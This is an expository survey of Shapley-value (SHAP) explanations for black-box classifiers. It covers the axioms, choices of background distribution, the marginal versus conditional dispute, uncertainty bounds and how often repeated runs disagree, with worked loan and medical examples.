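# Shapley-value explanations of black-box classifiers: their stability, and what several explanation methods show together

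## Local explanations of a classifier and the Shapley value

Shapley-value explanations are a family of methods that explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input a numerical share of it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the arithmetic in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. SHAP, a 2017 method with a popular software package, applies it to predictive models. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services now use these explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).

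A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class, for instance a loan application to "approve" or "deny". Each input is a list of features, such as income and repayment history, and the output is usually a score or a probability for one of the classes. Some classifiers are easy to interpret, such as a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, where each feature has one coefficient and the coefficients together fully describe how the score depends on the features. Deep neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, perform so many operations that nobody can get such a description from their parameters, so they are black boxes even to people who can inspect every parameter.

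A global explanation of a black box covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, and a local explanation covers one prediction. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the difference with a linear model. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is global because it is the same for everyone, while the product $\beta_i x_i$ is local because it is what feature $i$ adds to one applicant's score. A list of such numbers, one per feature, is an attribution. Even this simple attribution relies on an implicit comparison. If the coefficient for age is 0.1, a forty-year-old gets 4 points for age only by comparison with an applicant aged zero.

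LIME, an early and influential local method, can reveal flaws in a classifier that its accuracy does not. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes altered copies of one input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

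### Dividing the worth of a game

The game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that players could evaluate every prospect a game might bring them, but for many games it gave no way to evaluate the prospect of having to play. To fill this gap, Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, sought a number for what a game is worth to each player.

The games in question are cooperative. There is a set $N$ of $d$ players, and a function $v$ gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$, meaning every group that might form; the empty group is worth nothing. Chen and colleagues offer the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. How much of the profit is due to one of them? The obvious test is to see how much profit rises when that person joins the others, but the answer depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to let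 the players arrive one at a time, record how much the worth goes up when player $i$ comes in, and average this marginal contribution over all $d!$ possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in it. Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$. If those people form the coalition $S$, they can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting the orders accordingly gives the form in which the formula usually appears:

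$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is simply the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the law and 0 if it cannot. If the parties enter the chamber in random order, the large one turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it enters third or fourth of the six. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and the small parties get 2/15 each. These values are close to the parties' shares of seats, but in a parliament with two parties of 48 seats and four of one seat, each one-seat party gets 1/10 with only 1% of the seats, because either large party can win with three small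 ones and without the other large party.

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable rule among many. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, which modern accounts give as four. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the worth of the full group. Under symmetry, two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares, and under the null-player condition a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Linearity concerns combinations of games: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two. (Shapley's own list had three axioms, one of which did the work of both efficiency and the null player.)

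*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sketches the short proof of uniqueness. Take any group $T$ and the game that has value 1 when all of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so they get 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and must split the 1 equally, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every cooperative game is a weighted sum of games of this type, so linearity fixes the shares in every game.

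How much this uniqueness matters depends on the conditions. Serrano regards linearity as the condition with the least moral content, more a convenience for calculation than a principle of fair division. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that linearity is not needed, because the same formula follows from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same payoff in both. When the players are features, such as income, fairness to them is not a reason to accept the axioms, so the case for the axioms has to rest on whether they help describe the model well.

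### From players to features

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the idea to classifiers seven years before SHAP. The features are the players, and the prediction for one input replaces the profit. Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, a classifier that expects two features cannot run on one. Chen and colleagues stress that a model becomes a game only once someone defines what the absence of a feature means.

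The definition is called the value function. The simplest value function uses a fixed substitute input, called the baseline. Features in $S$ keep the applicant's values, and all others take the baseline's values. The attribution depends on the choice of baseline.

A loan classifier with two yes-or-no features is small enough to show the whole calculation. It approves the loan (output 1) if income is high and repayment history is good, and otherwise denies it (output 0). The applicant has both, so the input is (1,1). The baseline is (0,0), which means low income and bad repayment history.

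| Features treated as known | Input to the classifier | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 |
| income | (1,0) | 0 |
| history | (0,1) | 0 |
| income and history | (1,1) | 1 |

There are two orders. If income comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 0, and history then raises it from 0 to 1. If history comes first, the contributions swap. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1/2. The second formula gives the same result, with a weight of 1/2 on each of the two coalitions that income can join:

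$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\,[0-0]+\tfrac12\,[1-0]=\tfrac12$$

This is the game from the uniqueness proof, with $T$ consisting of both features, so the answer follows from the axioms alone.

The two attributions of $1/2$ divide the difference between the classifier's output for this applicant and its output for the baseline, $f(1,1)-f(0,0)=1$. They do not mean that a low income would reduce the applicant's output by half, since the classifier denies the loan if either feature is 0. For an applicant with low income and good history, $(0,1)$, the output is 0, as it is for every combination of that applicant's values with the baseline's. Both attributions are therefore 0, even though the classifier would approve the loan if this applicant's income were high.

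### What SHAP added, and what it costs

By 2017 researchers had several ways of producing attributions and little idea how they were related. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six of them, LIME included, have a common form. Each replaces the model, for the one input in question, by a sum

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

in which $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's actual output when all the features are present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets 0. The third, consistency, compares two models: if a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the second must not be lower. Building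 on Young's result, they proved that only the Shapley values have all three. LIME with its usual settings fails local accuracy, consistency or both.

The theorem singles out one attribution for a given value function but, as Sarpong and Commey point out, does not specify which value function to use. Lundberg and Lee proposed the model's expected output given the values of the known features. The calculation then starts from $\phi_0$, the average prediction when no feature is known, and the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and $\phi_0$. Lundberg and Lee also found a practical shortcut called Kernel SHAP. It is a regression like LIME's, with the weights on the altered copies chosen so that its solution is the set of Shapley values.

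A shortcut was necessary because the exact formula needs the value of every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ of them. Ten features form about a thousand coalitions, twenty a million and thirty a billion. Sarpong and Commey call exact computation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Computation can be slow even with few features, because the value of one coalition is often an average over many substitute inputs. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 predictions on a credit dataset with ten features, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 substitute inputs, and a single configuration took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

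Most users therefore estimate Shapley values. One method draws $M$ orders at random and averages the marginal contributions over them. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Similarly, Kernel SHAP usually runs its regression on a sample of coalitions. Tree ensembles are the main exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly in time polynomial in their size.

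### Gradients and counterfactuals

Gradient methods, another kind of local explanation, measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, which is the nearest thing a deep network has to a linear model's coefficient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used them to make saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that bear on its classification. A plain gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even for a feature that raised the output to that level. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) avoids this with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

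A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction, without assigning shares to the features. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. In the small loan classifier, the low-income applicant's attributions were both 0, but the counterfactual explanation is that a high income would have led to approval.

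### Stability, faithfulness and the world

An explanation is stable to the extent that it changes little when something that should not matter is varied, such as the random sample behind an estimate. For example, a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of attributions from a bank would get much the same list the next day if the explanation were stable. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one applicant with the same credit model, and the two lists of the three most important features had none in common.

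A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, meaning correct about the model. A program that printed "income, history, age" for every applicant of every bank would be perfectly stable, but its output would contain no information about any classifier. Faithfulness is harder to check than stability because there is usually no correct explanation of a black box to compare with.

An explanation can be accurate about a classifier without telling us anything about the world. The word "Posting" influenced the newsgroup classifier, so LIME correctly listed it, but anyone who inferred that atheists are fond of the word would be wrong. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, traces much disagreement about what makes a good explanation to whether people want to explain the model or the world. An engineer debugging the current model may need to know only which features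 drive its outputs, but a researcher who wants to know why borrowers default needs a model that has learned a real pattern among borrowers and an explanation that shows that pattern.

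## How absent features are filled in from a background distribution

The values that stand in for unknown features usually come from a background distribution, a population of inputs such as a bank's past applicants. For an applicant $x$ and a set $S$ of known features, the value function is the classifier's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from the background:

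$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[f(x_S,R_{\bar S})\right]$$

$R$ is a random row of the background, and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. If no feature is known, $v$ is the average output over the background, the $\phi_0$ from which SHAP starts. (Shapley's games give the empty group a worth of 0. Subtracting the average output from every $v(S)$ achieves this without changing any attribution.)

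A single baseline is a background with only one row, such as the applicant with low income and bad history in the loan example. Marginal filling-in draws substitutes from the whole background, regardless of the applicant's known values. If the applicant has a high income, the substitute repayment history can come from a past applicant with any income. Conditional filling-in uses only rows that match the applicant on the known features, so the substitute history comes from someone who also had a high income. The value function for conditional filling-in is $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(R)\mid R_S=x_S]$.

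In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prove that marginal and conditional filling-in give the same result when the features are independent of one another. Independence means, for example, that people with high incomes have the same mix of repayment histories as everyone else. Many papers call marginal filling-in "interventional" and conditional filling-in "observational", although *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a version that follows the causal relations among the features.

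### Three small examples

When absent features are filled in from the marginal distribution, the attributions against a whole background are the average of the attributions computed using each of its rows as the only baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) derive this from the linearity of the Shapley value in *The Explanation Game*. The small loan classifier, which approves only applicants with both a high income and a good history, therefore needs four comparisons. The applicant is again (1,1).

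| Background row (income, history) | Share of background | Income gets | History gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | $1-a-b-c$ | 0 | 0 |

Compared with someone who has a low income and a good history, the applicant differs only in income, so income gets all the credit for the approval. Averaging over the rows gives

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\frac a2+b,\qquad \phi_{\text{history}}=\frac a2+c$$

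and income ranks first whenever $b$ is larger than $c$. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 20 had neither advantage, 50 had only a good history, 10 had only a high income and 20 had both. Income then gets 0.6 and history 0.2. At another bank, where 50 had only a high income and 10 only a good history, the numbers are the other way round for the same applicant and the same classifier.

Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose classifier recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. They calculated the attributions for a man who lifts well:

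| Source of the missing values | Being male | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: a random applicant | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A separate random applicant for each missing feature | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional: a random applicant with the same known values | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The classifier treats the two features identically. But nine in ten applicants are male, so being male barely distinguishes this applicant from the others, and someone who checked the first row of the table for sex discrimination would see hardly any.

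In a linear model, marginal filling-in depends only on the background's averages. When feature $i$ becomes known, its average $\mu_i$ gives way to the applicant's value $x_i$ and the rest of the sum stays the same. The marginal contribution is therefore equal in every order:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Suppose income, in thousands, has a weight of 0.1 in an approval score. For an applicant with an income of 40, the attribution to income is +1 if the background mean is 30 and −2 if it is 60. Income therefore counts in the applicant's favor in one explanation and against them in the other, though the score is the same.

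The third example shows the difference between marginal and conditional filling-in. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The input is (1,1).

| Features treated as known | $v$, marginal | $v$, conditional |
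|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. With marginal filling-in, knowing $x_2$ does not change the average output, because $x_1$ still comes from a random row. With conditional filling-in, the average output rises to 1, because every row with $x_2=1$ also has $x_1=1$. The attributions are (0.5, 0) with marginal filling-in and (0.25, 0.25) with conditional filling-in.

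### The dispute over dependent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as filling in absent features from their conditional distribution. Because it is hard to estimate how each group of features depends on the others, their Kernel SHAP assumes independence and uses the marginal distribution instead. In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland tried to fix this with better estimates of the conditional distribution. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), they argued that marginal attributions can be incorrect when features are highly correlated. Janzing and colleagues responded that Kernel SHAP was right to use the marginal distribution and that SHAP's conditional definition was wrong.

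Their argument starts from the difference between an applicant's real income and the number entered into the classifier. In the world, income, age and repayment history may affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. Inside the computer, only the entered numbers cause the output, and a person can change one of them while leaving the others alone. To find an input's effect on the output, one should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is marginal filling-in. With conditional filling-in, fixing one input also shifts the others, and the input gets credit for their effects, which is why the ignored copy has an attribution of 0.25.

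The ignored feature $x_2$ gets an attribution above zero because knowing it raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. The null-player condition, under which a player who never adds anything gets nothing, holds for the game $v$ but not for the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi show that other familiar properties also hold for the game but not for the model. In one of their examples, the output is $100x+y$, and the data contain (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) equally often. With conditional filling-in, $y$ gets about 16 at the input (1,0) and about −8 at (1,1). Raising $y$ raises the output but lowers the attribution of $y$, because $y=1$ is a sign that $x$ may be 0. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three, but conditional filling-in gave attributions to the other seven as well.

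Conditional filling-in also has a practical problem, because exact matches are rare for features like income. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's values, fixing a single feature leaves only the applicant's own row. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets the whole difference, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches as well, but the attributions changed with how near a match had to be.

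Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches on linear models, taking $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the correct attribution. They trained one set of models on random groups of features from smartphone sensor data. The marginal attributions came closer to the correct ones, but this is weak evidence for the marginal approach because $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is itself the formula for the marginal attribution. The case for that approach therefore depends on the causal argument.

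The example of the copy can also support the case against marginal filling-in. To calculate (0.5, 0), marginal filling-in runs the model on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Suppose a second model outputs 1 only if both features are 1. The two models agree on all real inputs, because there the features are always equal. Yet marginal filling-in gives (0.5, 0) for the first and (0.25, 0.25) for the second, entirely because the models differ on inputs that never occur. Conditional filling-in uses only real inputs, so it gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models and cannot show which of the two features a model uses.

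Filling in absent features can easily produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with a third feature that is the product of the first two. If the third feature's value is taken from another row, it almost always no longer equals that product. The model was not trained on such inputs and can only extrapolate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels as a dog. If missing pixels are replaced with black, the explanation for a real picture of a dog depends partly on this tendency. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), even a model that matches the true function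 on all real data can get very different attributions from that function if the two differ elsewhere.

Frye, Feige and Rowat objected to such impossible inputs in 2019, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two ways to avoid them. One trains a model to fill in realistic values, and the other trains a model to predict $v(S)$ directly. Both add a second trained model, so an odd attribution may come from that model or from the classifier.

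Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither approach is better in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional filling-in still gave it an attribution because it is correlated with features the model uses. This is an error if the goal is to learn what the model computes. It could usefully warn someone who suspects that a model relies on a stand-in for a forbidden feature, although a simple check of the correlations could do the same.

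Chen and colleagues then tested the two purposes separately. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional attribution, then set them to the population mean one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But for a model of this kind, setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal attribution, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well. For the second purpose, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the model had left out. When they instead fitted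 a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, marginal attributions did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in a catch-22. Marginal filling-in relies on unrealistic inputs, and conditional filling-in requires estimating up to $2^d$ distributions, one for every set of known features. Conditional attributions also depend on which features are included. In the loan classifier, let high income and good history be independent, each with a frequency of 50% among past applicants. For the applicant (1,1), income and history each get 3/8. Now add a second credit agency's record, which always agrees with the first. Income rises to 5/12, and each record gets 1/6. The classifier's decisions are the same, but income, which had tied with history,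 now gets more than twice the attribution of either record. The two records together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that history had alone.

One solution is to use knowledge of which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* derives attributions for a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that run through other features. Frye, Feige and Rowat averaged only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that is redundant given its causes would get no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such prior knowledge a serious limitation, and few users of a credit model could supply that knowledge.

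The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditional filling-in as the standard and uses large pretrained models to estimate it. If the goal is only to find out which inputs a classifier uses, the argument of Janzing and colleagues is convincing, because conditional filling-in can give credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. But advocates of their approach have to accept that its attributions depend partly on how the classifier behaves on inputs that nobody will submit.

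### Whether each background is a different question

Whether absent features are filled in marginally or conditionally, an analyst must still choose the background population. The first two examples suggest that a bank can change the reasons it gives for a decision without changing the decision or the classifier, which is a serious objection. Merrick and Taly reply that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to something else, so changing the background changes the question being answered. They cite psychological research that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student whose work gets a B+ from grading software will want a comparison with work that got an A−, not with all the work handed in.

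They too used a model of Lending Club defaults. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. With all applications as the background, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00, and the number of recently opened accounts had 0.10. With only accepted applications as the background, the four attributions were 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.11, in the same order. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) reports a similar case in medicine. A model predicted high mortality for a 67-year-old man, and the main reasons were his age and sex when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with men over 60, neither mattered, and he might have no cause for concern.

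The reply's arithmetic is correct. An income of 40 is above a mean of 30 and below a mean of 60, so both attributions are right. If an explanation is unstable only when it changes with something that should not matter, a change of question does not make it unstable. But this defence works only if someone chose the question first and then a background to fit it. According to *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), analysts often use the full training sample, a random subsample or a few cluster centres because these are representative or save computing time. If the bank switches from one of these to another, or draws a new random subsample, and an applicant's list of reasons changes as a result, the applicant has not asked a new question.

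Even a specific question can leave the choice of background open. When an applicant asks why others got a loan, "others" could mean people whose recorded outcome was favourable or people to whom the model gives a favourable prediction, a distinction drawn by Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. Both groups include applicants in quite different circumstances, so Albini and colleagues prefer to compare a rejected applicant with similar people whom the model would accept. This requires deciding who counts as similar, and they used the 100 nearest neighbours. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, instead give each background row a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input, at a rate the user has to set. This rate can change the sign of an attribution. A prediction may be above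 the population average but below the predictions for all similar inputs, in which case a feature can have a positive attribution against the population and a negative one against the neighbours.

An attribution averaged over a large background may also resemble none of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction that customers would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 bicycles, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with single background rows. Its attribution was positive in some comparisons and negative in others, and these cancelled out. The average correctly explains why the prediction was 210 rather than the average number, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the hour hardly mattered. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the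 spread of the individual comparisons or grouping those with similar attributions.

The contrastive reply does not extend to conditional filling-in, because the comparison group changes with each set of known features and there is no fixed group to contrast the applicant with. Merrick and Taly note that their formula cannot express conditional filling-in.

Which comparison suits a user depends mostly on what they want to do with the explanation. A rejected applicant who hopes to be accepted next time has good reason to ask about similar people who were accepted, since the applicant could realistically reach their situation. Someone with new accounts and no mortgage will learn little from a comparison with home-owners who have banked for decades. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that agrees with the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable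 features can get an attribution. An auditor who suspects age discrimination needs a background in which age varies. A doctor with one patient may want a comparison with people of the same age and sex, while a health service deciding whom to invite for check-ups may want the whole population.

Albini and colleagues measured how well explanations help to overturn an unfavourable decision on three public datasets, and the background of nearest neighbours did best. This result supports using that background for rejected applicants, but it is little evidence for using it with auditors or doctors. Even for applicants, the attributions were not enough, because two people can have similar attributions for a feature although one would have to raise it and the other to lower it. Albini and colleagues therefore add the direction in which the similar, accepted people differ from the applicant.

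Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no comparison stands out. To explain why an output differs from the model's average, Hentschel proposes a default background made up only of real rows whose predictions are close to that average. Two analysts with the same model and data would then get the same background. If few rows lie near the average, as can happen when a classifier is nearly always confident, the analyst has to include rows further away. Hentschel also acknowledges that the composite inputs can still be unrealistic, even though each background row is real. The proposal is best understood as a convention that makes explanations easier to compare but does not help users who have a more specific question.

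Without a convention for choosing the background, or a stated question to guide the choice, someone with a stake in the result can pick a background that makes a feature look unimportant. Readers therefore need to know which background an attribution used and why.

### Bounds when the distribution is uncertain

Even when everyone agrees on the question, nobody knows the exact distribution of the comparison population. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) calculate how much an attribution can change while the distribution stays within stated limits. They assume that every feature is either 0 or 1 and that the features are independent, so the background distribution is fully described by each feature's probability of being 1.

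Their example is a classifier with features $x$, $y$ and $z$ that accepts an input if at most one of them is 1. The features could be three warning signs on a loan application. For an applicant with no warning signs, the attribution of $z$ is

$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y)$$

The absence of a warning sign counts for more when most people have the sign. If $p_x$ and $p_y$ are both 1/2, the absence of sign $z$ gets an attribution of $p_z/3$. When three quarters of the population have $z$, its absence gets 0.25 and ranks first, ahead of 0.1875 for each of the others. When only a quarter have it, its absence gets about 0.08 and ranks last, behind about 0.15 for each of the others.

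For every classifier of this kind, no probability in the formula is squared or raised to a higher power, so the attribution changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed. Its largest and smallest values therefore occur where every probability is at one end of its permitted interval. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such combinations, and calculating the attribution at each gives the exact range. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, and Cifuentes and colleagues prove that no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The result holds even for decision trees, for which a single attribution is quick to compute.

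To see how much this matters on real data, they used 20,640 California housing records with eight features, each reduced to 0 or 1. They trained a decision tree to predict whether house values were above average, estimated the probabilities from samples of the data, and explained 20 predictions at all 256 corners. For one prediction, with samples of 0.4% of the data, median income and closeness to the ocean were clearly the two most important features, but their order depended on the distribution. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always came first. But even at 6.4%, the three highest-ranked features still depended on the distribution for 4 of the 20 predictions, and at 12.8% the complete ranking did for 10 of them.

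A ranking of two features can hold even when their attribution ranges overlap, because the two attributions may rise and fall together. In the housing data, at a sample size of 0.4%, the range for house age overlapped with the ranges for three other features, but age ranked at least as high as each of them at every corner of the permitted region. A bank could use this test to report only rankings that hold throughout the region.

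Cifuentes and colleagues say they have no reason to expect the features in the housing data to be independent, and the calculation becomes much harder when features are dependent. Their ranges therefore leave out the cases where advocates of marginal and conditional filling-in disagree. The ranges also make sense only for uncertainty about a single population. For the applicant with an income of 40, a range from −2 to +1 would cover both backgrounds, but it would not show how 40 compares with a mean of 30 or with a mean of 60.

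## Stability across repeated runs and similar inputs

Two runs on the same applicant can produce different attributions, even if the bank compares the applicant with the same population both times, because the software usually works with samples. It uses about a hundred background rows instead of the whole population and, if there are many features, only a fraction of the possible coalitions.

A good explanation should not change when a new background sample is drawn from the same population, because both samples represent the same people. It may change if the population does, because that changes the question. The choice of coalitions should not matter either, since the Shapley formula covers all of them and a sample only estimates the result. However, two applicants who differ slightly may need quite different explanations if the classifier treats them differently. In *Shaping Up SHAP*,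 Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) use "stability" only for repeated runs on one input and call steadiness across similar inputs "robustness". They consider stability a precondition for robustness, because a method that gives one applicant different explanations on different runs can hardly be relied on to give two similar applicants the same one.

In a linear model, marginal attributions depend on the background data only through the feature averages, so the effect of sampling on a ranking can be calculated directly. Suppose an applicant's income is 40, the population mean is 30 and the model's weight on income is 0.1. Income's correct attribution is then 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 1. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20, the mean of 100 random rows is typically off by 2, and the attribution by 0.2. Suppose a second, unrelated feature has a correct attribution of 0.8 and the same typical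 error. The two features are then ranked in the wrong order in about 24% of runs, and two runs disagree about the order about 36% of the time. With 1,600 rows, the typical error falls to 0.05 and two runs disagree less than 1% of the time. If the second attribution were 0.2 instead of 0.8, 100 rows would be enough to keep disagreement below 1%.

### How often repeated runs disagree

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on four datasets: two about borrowers (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), one from a US census survey (ACS Income), and a small medical dataset on diabetes. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, two kinds of tree ensemble and two neural networks, including an FT-Transformer, which is designed for tabular data. They explained each test prediction five times with Kernel SHAP, using a new background of 100 rows each time, the number that SHAP's documentation commonly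 uses. The five runs gave ten pairs to compare.

They measured the difference between two runs in several ways. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}$. The Jaccard distance compares only each run's three features with the largest absolute attributions. It is 1 minus the fraction of features in either set that appear in both, so it is 0 if the sets are identical, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two do and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole rankings and gives more weight to the top.

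For the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds, the pairs of runs differed this often:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the two smaller datasets, most of the changes were around third place, and the leading feature usually stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, for 67.7% of borrowers, the five runs did not all produce the same leading feature. Yet the $\ell_2$ distance did not reveal these changes, since the share of pairs above the threshold Hwang and colleagues had set rounded to 0% on every dataset.

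They set these levels with two random models, because a raw distance is hard to interpret. For $\ell_2$ they imagined each run dividing a total attribution of $T=0.4$ among the features at random. On average, feature $i$ gets a share $m_i$ of the total, and roughly the top third of the features get 60–80% between them. If the division follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for splitting a fixed total, the expected squared distance between two runs is

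$$\frac{2T^2}{1+\kappa}\Bigl(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less randomness. For the ranking measures they used the Mallows model. It starts from one common ranking and makes any other ranking less probable by a constant factor for each pair of features in the opposite order. They tried a range of settings for both models and took the lowest resulting level as the threshold.

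The $\ell_2$ threshold is very lenient, at about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind with payments, so if the average prediction is near that rate, the attributions for someone with a predicted risk of 2% add up to about −0.05. Unless large positive and negative attributions cancel, the features could swap all their attributions without the change reaching the threshold.

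The threshold for the top three, by contrast, is easy to exceed. For German Credit it is 0.298, below the smallest possible difference of 0.5, so two runs exceed it whenever their top-three sets differ. An average distance of 0.298 also means that at least 30% of pairs drawn from the Mallows model exceed the threshold, slightly more than the 28% that Hwang and colleagues observed. Their percentages are therefore more useful as a measure of how often runs differ than as evidence of unusual disagreement. Such differences are still a problem for a bank that gives each applicant three reasons, if one of those reasons would often change on another run.

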